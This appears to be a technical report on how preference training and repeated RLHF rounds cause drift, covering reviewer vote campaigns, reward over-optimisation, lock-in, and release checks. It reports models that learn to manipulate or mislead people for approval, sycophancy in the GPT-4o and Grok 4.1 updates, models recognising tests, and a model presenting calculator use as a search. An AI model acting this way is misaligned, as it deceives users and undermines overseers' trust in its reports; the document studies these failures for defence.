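If 45% choose B but reviewers predicted 35% on average, each B supporter scores ln(0.45/0.35) ≈ 0.25. Each A supporter, at 55% against a predicted 65%, scores about −0.17. A minority can therefore score higher than the majority, which makes this scheme fairer to dissenters. A second score rewards accurate predictions. The scheme's guarantee assumes that nearly everyone else is honest and that reviewers don't coordinate, so it is weakest against an organised campaign.

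Other schemes could pay reviewers by contribution. The Shapley value, from game theory, gives each reviewer the average improvement their labels add, taken over every order in which the reviewers could have joined. If two people supply the same information, worth four points in total, each receives two. But if one of them opens a second account and submits the same labels again, the four points are split three ways and that person collects 2.67. Paying by Shapley value can therefore reward the fake accounts it was supposed to discourage. The developer also needs a test of what counts as an improvement, and on the medication question, whoever writes that test decides whether A's or B's supporters should be paid.

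Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. No payment scheme will deter someone who gains more from changing the model than from the fee, as the most determined attackers probably do.

### When a filter removes a sincere minority

Many defences look for people who vote unusually, and they can do the most harm when they discard honest minority votes. Min and colleagues tried discarding every Arena vote for a model whose chance of winning, estimated from past results, was below 30%, but their attacker still gained six or seven places. On a question where 27% of reviewers honestly prefer B, the same filter would discard all their votes and leave a unanimous result for A.

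A developer can't distinguish a manipulator from a dissenter by their choices alone. Someone who puts safety before privacy in 20 scenarios may disagree with the majority in all 20, just as someone who decided their votes in advance would. Consistency checks don't help, because an account that always chooses B is consistent. Someone who judges carefully on every subject except the one they want to influence can also easily pass the attention test that Cai and Li propose.

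Coyne asks whether developers should remove reviewers who give too many unexpected answers. That depends on the role the developer has given them. If they are supposed to apply the designers' own judgement, frequent disagreement is a good reason to retrain or replace them. If their answers are meant to be evidence of public opinion, removing them falsifies the evidence. If the developer has promised them authority, removing them amounts to cancelling votes because of how people voted.

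It is fairer to exclude reviewers for their conduct than for their answers. If forty accounts joined in the same hour and gave the same written reason, the developer should investigate them, whichever answer they chose. It should also report how many labels it removed for each answer and calculate the result with and without those labels.

The best check on a narrow result is a randomly selected panel, since nobody can choose to join it. If A gets 44% in an open vote and 55% from a random panel of 400, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The open vote may have attracted a campaign or people who care more about the subject. Either way, it should not set the default for everyone. Smaller distortions are much harder to detect. If 5% of the labels were fixed votes against A, its share would fall from 55% to 52.3%, and confirming that difference would take a panel of about 1,300 people, even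 if the open vote had no sampling error.

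## How training and repeated rounds cause drift

Even if every reviewer is careful and honest, the trained model can behave in a way that no reviewer asked for. Developers usually run more than one *round* of collecting labels, tuning the reward and training the model. After the first round, reviewers typically judge replies that the previous round's model wrote, so a small error in one round can affect the labels for the next. *Drift* is a change in behaviour or in the reward, over one or more rounds, that nobody chose.

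### Over-optimisation and what another round repairs

Over-optimisation usually begins only after an early stage of training in which the score and the real quality of the replies rise together. Tracing this with human reviewers would mean asking them about thousands of replies at every stage of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of people in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). The gold model labelled pairs of replies, and the researchers trained a smaller "proxy" reward model on those labels. They then trained against the proxy's score and tracked the gold score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the proxy is smaller to imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

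One of their methods was best-of-n, in which a model writes n replies and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gain in gold score followed a simple curve:

gain = d × (a − b × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and has disappeared when d reaches 10. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger proxy models and more labels reduced the problem but did not remove it.

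The natural remedy is to have reviewers judge the trained model's new replies, which gives the reward model labels on the kind of text its earlier labels didn't cover. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a language model of 410 million parameters against even smaller reward models, and a gold model of 7 billion parameters labelled replies to 1,000 prompts per round.

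In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the trained model had moved far from its starting point (a KL divergence of about 200). In the fourth round, the score stayed positive at the same distance because the newer reward models matched the gold model more closely. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth, whatever the researchers tried.

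Two of their choices mattered most. Training each reward model on the labels from every round so far worked better than using only the newest labels or a sample of fixed size. Restarting each round from the original model also helped. When the researchers continued from the previous round's model, it over-optimised again in the second round. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, partly because its replies had become too uniform for training to find better ones. Starting from a blend of earlier models' parameters gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs. Another round can therefore repair the reward model but may not repair a trained model that has already over-optimised.

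*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) gives a reason to doubt even the first kind of repair. The trained model writes the replies that reviewers label, so it influences what the next reward model learns, and ordinary training doesn't account for that influence. In their analysis, the trained model exploits the reward model's blind spots with poor replies that score highly, and feedback on those replies then reinforces the same blind spots. They add a term to training that limits the trained model's effect on the next reward model. This prevented alignment collapse in controlled tests and in a one-billion-parameter version of Llama.

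The quality of the new labels probably explains why the two studies differ. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the gold model defines quality, so a poor reply gets a low score by definition, and fresh labels correct the reward model. Human reviewers, however, can miss a fault. If the model has learned to sound reassuring about stopping a medicine, and most reviewers find this convincing, another round of labels confirms the error. The gold model also has one fixed set of preferences, so the experiment doesn't show what repeated rounds do to a 55/45 split.

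### When a label credits the wrong trait

A label records which reply a reviewer preferred, but not why. Suppose some replies to the medication question open by praising the user for being a caring friend. Reviewers are indifferent to the praise, but the starting model happens to add it slightly more often to its better replies. Suppose also that in 90% of the pairs where only one reply contains praise, the two replies are equally good, so each wins half the time. If the reply with praise is better in the other 10% and always wins there, it wins 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 55% of these pairs.

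Suppose also that each round trains the model to copy the winning replies. Let p be the share of replies with praise. Two replies drawn at random both contain praise with probability p², and exactly one does with probability 2p(1 − p). The share of praise among the winners, which becomes the model's new share, is

p² + 0.55 × 2p(1 − p) = p + 0.1p(1 − p).

If the share of replies with praise starts at 10%, it rises to 10.9% after one round, a change few people would notice. It passes half after about 23 rounds and 90% after about 44. If replies with praise win 60% of mixed pairs, the share reaches half in 12 rounds, and if they win 65%, it does so in 8.

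Drift is hard to detect in the early rounds. At the start only 18% of pairs are mixed, and distinguishing 55% from an even split takes about 400 mixed pairs. The developer would therefore need about 2,200 comparisons, and a reason to look for praise in particular. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026), presented at the ICML conference, found that preference training can amplify unwanted traits that merely accompany better answers.

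The illustration assumes that the 55% stays constant. The advantage might fade as the model's weaker replies disappear, because praise would no longer be a sign of the better reply. Reviewers might also tire of praise and start choosing replies without it. A developer who suspects that reviewers favor a particular trait can test this by showing them pairs of replies that differ only in that trait. If reviewers choose both versions equally often, the 55% came from other ways in which the replies with the trait were better.

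Developers can also slow the growth of traits they haven't thought of by drawing part of each round's training data from a fixed set of original replies. Suppose 10% of those replies contain praise, and the rest of the data consists of winning replies. The share of praise then settles at the following levels.

| Training data in each round | Praise wins 55% of mixed pairs | Praise wins 65% of mixed pairs |
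|---|---|---|
| Winners only | 100% | 100% |
| 90% winners, 10% original replies | 28% | 68% |
| 50% winners, 50% original replies | 11% | 14% |

This protection also limits traits that reviewers want, because the formula applies equally to them. If reviewers prefer replies that list the warning signs of a relapse, a training set that is half original replies will limit how much more common such replies become.

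### Training on approval

Users who supply feedback often had a preferred answer before they asked, so a reply can earn their approval by repeating it.

Suppose 55% of users who ask about a friend's medication already want to talk to the friend, 45% already want to phone the family, and all of them approve only of replies that agree with them. A model that always recommends talking to the friend earns approval from 55% of users. A model that works out what each user wants and recommends it earns approval from everyone, so training on approval favours the second model. That model also recommends talking to the friend in 55% of conversations, which matches the honest reviewers' split. A developer who looked only at the totals would conclude that the model represented public opinion well, although it was only repeating what each user already wanted to do.

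In early simulations reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from users played by other language models. Some models learned to manipulate users into approving. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved acceptably with the others. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what this kind of training can reward, but not how often real people would respond the same way.

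In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave real people only a few minutes to check each answer. Ordinary RLHF made the models more convincing without making them better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24% on a reading-comprehension task and 18% on a programming task. The problem therefore extends beyond pleasing a particular user to hired reviewers, whenever a wrong answer is hard to spot in the time available.

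*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, examines why people reward flattery. It found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, a sycophantic chatbot left participants more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A thumbs-up button would record such replies as successes, which fits OpenAI's experience with the April 2025 update of GPT-4o.

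Developers still have reason to listen to users. In the chat logs that Liu and colleagues studied, refusals made up less than 3% of the chatbots' replies, and they were about as common before complaints as before praise or no feedback. Complaints were therefore mostly about answers that had failed in some way, rather than about refusals.

Including the text of a user's complaint also changes how a reward model scores replies. The researchers used a reward model to compare a chatbot's original reply with its next one, written after the user had complained. On the LMSYS logs, the model scored the later reply higher in 58% of cases when the input included the complaint, but in only 25% when it didn't. Part of that gap must exist because a follow-up reply makes less sense without the message it answers. Even so, a developer who discards complaints loses the best available record of what the user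 meant to ask.

It makes sense to separate feedback on whether a reply met the request from approval of the advice. A user is a good judge of whether the chatbot understood that the friend has bipolar disorder, but their pleasure at hearing "you're right to phone his parents" is poor evidence that phoning them is right.

### When the checks are no longer independent

Catching any of these problems requires someone whose judgement the model hasn't influenced. Reviewers use chatbots in everyday life, and their opinions may move towards what the chatbots write. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who wrote with a biased AI assistant later shifted their own opinions on the subject. Some labels may also come directly from a chatbot, as when contractors copy its answers. On Community Notes, AI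 systems now write many of the notes that volunteers rate.

The judge model that checks the result may also have learned from similar preferences, as OpenAI says of its Model Spec Ranker. OpenAI's automated process proposed new rules based on how the ranker interpreted the written ones, so a different underlying model could have led to different proposals.

A judge trained on the same labels as the reward model can miss many errors that an independent judge would catch. Suppose 100 replies wrongly assure users that it is safe to stop taking a medicine. An independent judge that misses one in ten of these errors leaves 10 undetected. A judge trained on the reward model's labels shares its blind spot on 80 of the replies, so it misses all 80 and a tenth of the other 20, leaving 82 undetected. The developer would see the judge and the reward model agree almost perfectly.

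Two models trained on sound labels should agree, so a judge with similar training can still be useful. But agreement alone doesn't show whether both are right or both are wrong. Returning proposed rules to participants for review, the step that OpenAI's 2025 study left out, helps only while the developer can still find people who formed their views independently of the model.

### Retraining on replies that people choose

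A separate line of theory concerns models trained on their own output after people have picked the parts they like. This already happens with images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Midjourney, which shows users four versions of a picture and enlarges the one they pick. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures, and other developers can train on it.

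Ferbach and colleagues assume that people choose by the Bradley-Terry rule, extended from two candidates to any number, and that each new model perfectly reproduces the chosen output. They prove that the average reward rises every round, by an amount that depends on how much the rewards vary. As lower-scoring output disappears, that variation falls to zero, and only output with the highest reward remains.

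They also show that if people choose from a very large number of candidates, t rounds of retraining have the same effect as one ordinary RLHF run with the penalty β set to 1/t. In the medication scenario, each round multiplies the odds of A against B by 55/45. A model that starts with A and B equally likely gives A 88% of the time after ten rounds, as in the first section's calculation with β at 0.1. If people choose between only two candidates, reaching 88% takes about twice as many rounds.

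*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes this magnifying effect as raising a population's preferences to the power 1/β, which can be 10 or even 100. The model's wording also becomes less varied.

A developer usually filters the output before the public sees it, which adds another set of preferences. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models a company and a public that take turns choosing outputs. If they share some favourites, only those survive. If they share none, the company determines which outputs remain possible, and the public chooses among them. For example, if the company keeps only its favourite versions of answer A and the public prefers B, the model ends up with whichever version of A the public dislikes least. The public's feedback could never bring B back, even though it would look influential in every round.

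They also prove that when the company's and the public's favourites differ, no process of this kind can simultaneously keep what each side alone values, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same result from any starting point. The proofs assume fixed preferences and a training set that the model's own output eventually dominates. The theorem doesn't cover a company that regularly adds human writing or changes its filter in response to complaints.

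Wei and colleagues model users whose preferences are not fixed but move slightly each round towards the average of what the system produces. They tested the model with an image generator trained on ten classes of picture, including aeroplanes and cats. In each round the generator made 10,000 images, and a formula representing the users selected 5,000 for training. When the simulated users began by favouring aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they began by favouring cats, cats came to dominate instead. When real photographs made up 90% of each training set, all ten classes stayed close to their original shares.

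These results are easy to overinterpret. The simulated users wanted only aeroplanes at the start, so the experiment didn't begin with a slight majority. Changing how quickly their tastes moved had little other effect, and the takeover still happened, which suggests that repeated selection was its main cause. The researchers wrote the change in preferences into the formula, and no real person's preferences changed. At the strength of preference used for the images, the mathematical guarantee of a single stable outcome requires the model's own output to make up less than about one part in ten billion of the training data, whereas in the successful run it made up a tenth. Wei and colleagues describe their limit as conservative.

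Their most practical finding is that it matters which original data is added. They wanted four classes of image to keep a share of at least 8% each. An even mixture of real photographs made up half of the training data but did not achieve this after 20 rounds. A mixture weighted towards the four classes succeeded while making up only a third. A developer could similarly add carefully written versions of answer B to stop it disappearing, but would have to decide in advance which positions deserve protection.

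The best counterargument to predictions of collapse comes from Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*. They keep a separate reward for each of two groups and pick one at random for each selection. If they use the first group's reward a share q of the time, and the groups' favourite outputs are far enough apart, both kinds of output survive. With equal leakage κ on both sides, the long-run share of the first group's favourites lies between

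(q − κ) / (1 − κ) and q / (1 − κ).

Leakage (κ) measures how much one group's reward also boosts the other group's favourites, where 0 means not at all. For a 55/45 split with κ at 0.1, answer A ends up with between 50% and 61% of replies. Once κ reaches 0.45, the upper limit is 100%, so the theorem no longer rules out A making up all the replies.

The theory mainly covers selection from a large number of candidates, and the number matters a great deal. Suppose every member of the privacy camp picks A whenever it is available, and every member of the safety camp picks B. With K candidates and a current share p for A, the next round's share is

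0.55 × (1 − (1 − p)^K) + 0.45 × p^K.

For K = 2 this is exactly the growth formula for the irrelevant praise, so A eventually takes over. With three candidates A settles at 65%, with four at about 59%, and with many at close to 55%. A larger set nearly always contains something for both camps, whereas a pair often contains two replies of the same kind, and the larger camp then benefits from its lead. Developers who want to preserve a minority answer through repeated rounds should therefore let reviewers choose from several varied replies. To build the separate rewards, they also need to know which camp each reviewer belongs to, and those camps may differ between scenarios.

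### Lock-in in simulations and in chat logs

While the studies of retraining examine what a model produces, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines how the same loop affects people's beliefs. It defines *lock-in* as a state in which one set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

Their explanation is double counting. For example, a user might suspect that people with bipolar disorder can safely stop their medication after a good year. The chatbot learns this belief from users and repeats it. The user treats the chatbot as an independent source and becomes more confident. The chatbot then learns from that added confidence, so both become more confident without any new evidence.

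Qiu and colleagues express this as a mathematical model in which users and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user makes private observations and also listens to the AI, which combines what all the users believe. The group is certain to settle on a false value if

number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1.

A trust of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and 0.1 means discounting it tenfold. With 100 users, trust slightly above 0.1 on both sides is enough. This low threshold depends on the assumption that trust stays the same as the group grows, but Qiu and colleagues note that people usually give each person's opinion less weight in a larger group. They leave open how far fact-checking, and abilities that AI systems don't learn from users, would counteract the loop. The result concerns questions with a true answer,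 so it applies more directly to the risks of stopping a medicine than to the choice between privacy and safety.

They then simulated the process in ordinary language. A hundred copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, each held an opinion taken from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as population decline. In every round, the copies consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model that had read all their opinions. On all four topics, the group's views converged near one extreme. The hundred copies were told how far to trust the authority and had no other source of evidence, so the simulation shows how lock-in could happen under those conditions but isn't evidence that real users behave this way.

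To study real behaviour, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat's logs of about 838,000 conversations with 167,000 users over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, especially concepts related to morality, politics and religion. If models learn from users and then narrow users' thinking, this variety should fall faster after each new model version.

On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes that the researchers could test. Among the most active users, all six measures pointed to the same effect, but only two were statistically significant. The overall trends were less consistent. On value-laden subjects, variety fell among GPT-4's users but rose among GPT-3.5's, which doesn't fit a general narrowing of thought. Users may also have changed what they used each model for. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are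 not certain what caused the drops. A narrower range of messages also doesn't show that people's beliefs changed, since someone may stop discussing politics with a chatbot but keep the same political views.

They suggest that AI companies could test the idea properly by randomly assigning users to different versions. The retraining results are mathematically sound but depend on strong assumptions. Until someone runs such a test, lock-in among real users remains a reasonable but unconfirmed worry.

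### When a community changes its mind

Communities also change their values for good reasons, and a model that never followed those changes would fail in a different way. Several remedies for drift make that failure more likely.

Suppose new research shows that relapses after stopping medication come sooner than people thought, and the share of reviewers who prefer answer B ("tell the family now") rises from 45% to 70%. If 90% of each round's training data still comes from a fixed set in which 55% of replies give answer A, the growth formula predicts that the model will settle at about 54% for A. The fixed data that kept the aeroplanes from taking over would also keep the model from adopting the community's new view. Pooling labels from every round, which worked best for Wolf and colleagues, delays change too. If 55% of labels favour A in each of three rounds and 40% do in a fourth, the average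 is 51.25%, so A remains ahead although most current reviewers prefer B.

Qiu and colleagues point out that an AI system's influence on people is not necessarily harmful or irreversible, so knowing that a chatbot caused a shift in the labels isn't enough to tell whether the shift is legitimate. Reviewers who move towards B after a chatbot accurately explains the risk of a sudden relapse have learned something. The same shift is much less legitimate if it happens because the chatbot has repeated B for a year and reviewers no longer hear the case for A.

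Developers can look for signs of whether the model caused a change in reviewers' views. A change that also appears among people who rarely use the model is less likely to come from it, but these people may be older or less interested in technology, so the comparison has to allow for that. If reviewers' views changed before the model's replies did, the model probably didn't start the change. Reviewers' written reasons may mention the new research, or they may only repeat phrases the chatbot often uses. None of these signs is conclusive, and OpenAI acknowledges that its methods do not yet capture how principles shift over time.

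The more reliable safeguard is to have people decide whether the model's default answer should change, rather than letting it drift. A developer who suspects that values have shifted can show a new panel the old majority answer, the new one and the best arguments for each, then ask whether to change the default. The developer should also tell the panel that the model may have contributed to the shift. If the panel still prefers the new answer, the developer can replace the old reference replies, give the outdated labels less weight and publish the reasons.

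## Detecting drift and deciding whether to release

Drift does the most harm when a developer releases a model without noticing that it has drifted. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o whose test results had generally looked good.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out the update to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April. Besides the reward based on thumbs clicks, the update included fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its primary reward, and that the clicks probably added to the sycophancy that followed, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI account from the week of the rollback, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs reward, so it is unclear how much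 of the effect came from that reward alone.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The combined model also did well in offline tests, which score replies to prepared prompts, and in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its measures of deception mainly to track progress. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but according to OpenAI nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, partly because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

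Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation from November 2025, cites four employees who said that users in the A/B test were also more likely to come back daily. Unlike OpenAI's account, The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too sycophantic and that managers approved it anyway to prioritise engagement. If that is right, the managers overruled a specific warning rather than a vague unease.

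By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, from March, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder, the March version also had sycophancy problems.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, offer some users an early trial and describe the known limitations of even small updates. Its most important promise was to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release, even when the only evidence is indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. This directly addresses the failure in April, when the company had a warning but no rule that let such a warning block a release.

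### Two later cases

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less harmful side effect that took months to trace. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. Staff looked again after GPT-5.4 and found that a personality option called Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The rate of mentions per reply was about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it.

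They then compared replies to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to be higher for replies with those words. This reward applied only when the Nerdy option was on, yet mentions of the creatures grew at nearly the same relative rate when the option was off. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because developers reused the model's replies as examples in later training. The irrelevant praise described in the previous section would spread in much the same way.

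xAI had measured a more serious side effect when it released Grok 4.1 in November 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) includes tests for both deception and sycophancy. Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please* reports that the sycophancy score, where lower is better, rose from 0.07 for the previous model to 0.19 for the version that reasons before answering and 0.23 for the version that doesn't. The deception rate also rose, from 0.43 to 0.49 and 0.46, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*, although xAI had trained the model to be honest. The company's announcement, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Grok 4.1*, explains that it had optimised style and personality using AI models as judges. That is a plausible cause, but none of these sources establishes it.

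### Five checks before release

An *anchor set* is a fixed set of scenarios and trusted labels that the developer uses to measure every round but never trains on. For the medication scenario, it could contain the emergency version, where nearly everyone agrees, and the calm version, with its 55/45 split recorded as a split. The developer checks whether the reward model still scores the trusted reply higher in the emergency, and how often the trained model gives answer A in the calm version. If that share was 60% after the first round and is 85% now, training has moved the model even though the labels haven't changed. An anchor set can detect this gradual movement, but it misses faults outside its scenarios. It also can't show whether a growing gap between the model and the old labels comes from drift in the model or a change in the community's views.

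OpenAI has published something close to an anchor set. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that test 225 points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The grader applies OpenAI's rules rather than a community's labels, and the prompts change with the Spec, so older models can lose marks for breaking rules that OpenAI wrote after training them. A developer who needs to update an anchor set should keep the old version and run both.

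Models can also recognise tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from a test or from real use. It classified about 99% or more of conventional test material as tests, but only 5% of real conversations. In another experiment, OpenAI found that a model's honesty depended on what it believed the grader would reward. Anchor scenarios should therefore read like ordinary messages.

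The next check is a fresh panel of people who have never used the tuned model. They compare its replies with replies from the first round, without knowing which is which. Newcomers may find a soothing tone evasive even if regular reviewers have become used to it. A fresh panel won't catch a mistake that most people share, such as the belief that someone who feels well can stop any medicine. Recruiting such a panel is also difficult when a chatbot is popular. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and people who avoid it may differ from its users in other ways.

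A more practical version uses people who are new to the scenarios and haven't tried the candidate model. When Hitzig and colleagues tested CoVal's rubrics, newcomers who had seen neither the conversations nor the criteria preferred the higher-scoring reply about as often as returning participants did. This suggests that the rubrics also reflected the preferences of people who hadn't written them.

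Before training the language model, the developer can also have the previous and new reward models score the same stored replies. Suppose the old reward model scored A 0.20 above B and the new one scores it 0.35 above. An accuracy test would show no change, because both models prefer A. But with the penalty β at 0.1, the idealised calculation from the first section predicts that the language model would give A in 97% of replies, up from 88%. This comparison takes little compute and can catch a sudden change from a bad batch of labels. It misses errors that both reward models learned from the same older labels, and it can miss slow drift unless the developer also keeps the first round's reward model for comparison.

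Some tests check for known side effects, such as flattery, padding and unfounded confidence. To test for sycophancy, a developer can ask the medication question once neutrally, once as a user who is about to phone the parents, and once as a user who wants to keep the secret. If the advice changes to suit the user while the facts stay the same, the model is sycophantic. Such tests can detect a small increase in a listed fault, but they miss faults that nobody thought to list, as happened with the goblins.

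Prepared questions also don't show how often a fault will occur in real use. Williams and colleagues estimate this by replaying recent conversations. They remove the old model's last reply, have the candidate model write a new one, and count 20 kinds of misbehaviour using graders whose instructions they fixed beforehand. After release, they repeat the count on real traffic. For kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from difficult prompts. But its estimates for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. It also underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

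Reading samples by hand gives the best chance of finding a fault that nobody has listed. If a habit appears in 1% of replies, someone who reads 300 has a 95% chance of seeing it. Noticing it is harder, because a single instance, such as one mention of a goblin, looks harmless. Readers should therefore compare many old and new replies to the same prompts side by side. They will still miss rare faults and may get used to common ones. Automated audits of replayed conversations can cover far more text, although OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

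The search for failures should continue after release. OpenAI uses AI judges to find past conversations in which the user's mood got worse and assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong. This can reveal failures that nobody reported, but it would probably miss sycophancy, since flattery tends to improve the user's mood.

### How many comparisons a check needs

Suppose the reward model agreed with a fresh sample of reviewers' choices 75% of the time in the first round, and the developer wants to know if agreement falls to 70%. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of independent comparisons in each round is roughly

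n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²,

where p1 and p2 are the two agreement rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Here this gives 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.21) / 0.0025, or about 1,250. With only 200 comparisons per round, the chance of detecting the fall is about 20%, so a panel of that size would usually report no significant change.

Slow drift is much harder to detect between neighbouring rounds. The table assumes that agreement falls by one percentage point each round.

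| Rounds since the first | Agreement | Comparisons needed per round to detect the fall since the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | about 30,000 |
| 2 | 73% | about 7,500 |
| 5 | 70% | about 1,250 |
| 10 | 65% | about 330 |

A developer who collects 1,250 comparisons per round and checks only against the previous round has less than a 10% chance of noticing each one-point fall. Every round could pass while agreement fell from 75% to 65%. Comparing each round with the first measures the total fall. Similarly, comparing the update that was rolled back in 2025 with the March version would not have revealed sycophancy that the March version already had. If a panel deliberately changes a default, the developer should start a new baseline for that question and keep the old baseline for the others.

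The 1,250 comparisons must be independent. If each reviewer supplies 20, and comparisons by the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.05, the formula for clustered samples in the section on label quality reduces the effective sample size by a factor of 1.95. The developer then needs about 2,440 comparisons. Hitzig and colleagues allowed for this clustering when they calculated CoVal's margins of error.

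An anchor set can need fewer comparisons, because the developer tests the same scenarios each time and only changed verdicts matter. If 10% of verdicts go from right to wrong and 5% go from wrong to right, about 470 scenarios are enough to detect the resulting five-point fall. But a larger sample can't correct for scenarios that don't resemble real use.

Conditions can also change between rounds. In many of the categories Williams and colleagues tracked, misbehaviour rates varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to system prompts may explain part of this. Measuring over several weeks is therefore safer than relying on one day's traffic.

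### What to record, and what deletion can't undo

When a check fails, the developer has to find the cause and remove it. That is only possible with records made at the time. For each label, they should include:

- the batch, the date, how the reviewer joined and a code for the reviewer
- the exact question and replies, and their order on the screen
- the model that wrote each reply
- the label's weight, and every reward model that learned from it
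- every trained model that learned from those reward models, and any later training data that contains its replies.

The reviewer codes make it possible to remove one person's labels or a whole campaign's, and to enforce the per-reviewer limits described earlier. To protect reviewers' privacy, an outside polling firm can hold the list that connects codes to names.

Deleting labels doesn't undo their effect on models already trained with them. Suppose an organised group submits labels in round 3 and the developer discovers this in round 6. The developer has to train a new reward model without those labels, then resume training from the round 2 model, the last version before the campaign. The developer also has to check honest labels from later rounds, since reviewers may have been choosing between replies that the affected models wrote, and remove any of those replies that became training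 examples.

The goblins show that a habit can outlast its source. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy option. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins, and published a command that removes the instruction for users who want them. An instruction like this can hide a habit within hours, as OpenAI tried to do on the Sunday night in 2025, but it doesn't remove the habit from the model.

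### Rules for release, rollback and pause

The developer should set limits for each check before seeing the results, since it is easy to explain away a bad number when a launch is due. Finding no statistically significant fall is a poor reason to release. Suppose agreement was 75% in the first round and is 73% now, with 1,250 comparisons each time. The two-point fall isn't significant, but its margin of error is about 3.4 points, so the true fall could exceed five. If the limit is five points, the developer needs more comparisons before deciding.

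Five independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will raise at least one alarm in 23% of rounds where nothing has changed. If a single check fails, the developer should therefore delay the release until they have repeated the check on new data, unless the possible harm is severe.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| All results are within their limits and readers find no fault | Release to a small group of users, then widen |
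| The numbers look good but several testers object | Hold the release and build a test for what they describe |
| Agreement with the anchor set falls, but a fresh panel prefers the new replies | Hold the release and ask a panel whether the default should change |
| A released model has a serious fault that an earlier version lacks | Roll back first and look for the cause afterwards |
| The previous version has the fault too | Go back further, or restrict the model while retraining it |
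| Labels or rewards are causing a serious fault and nobody can trace the source | Pause training on that reward |

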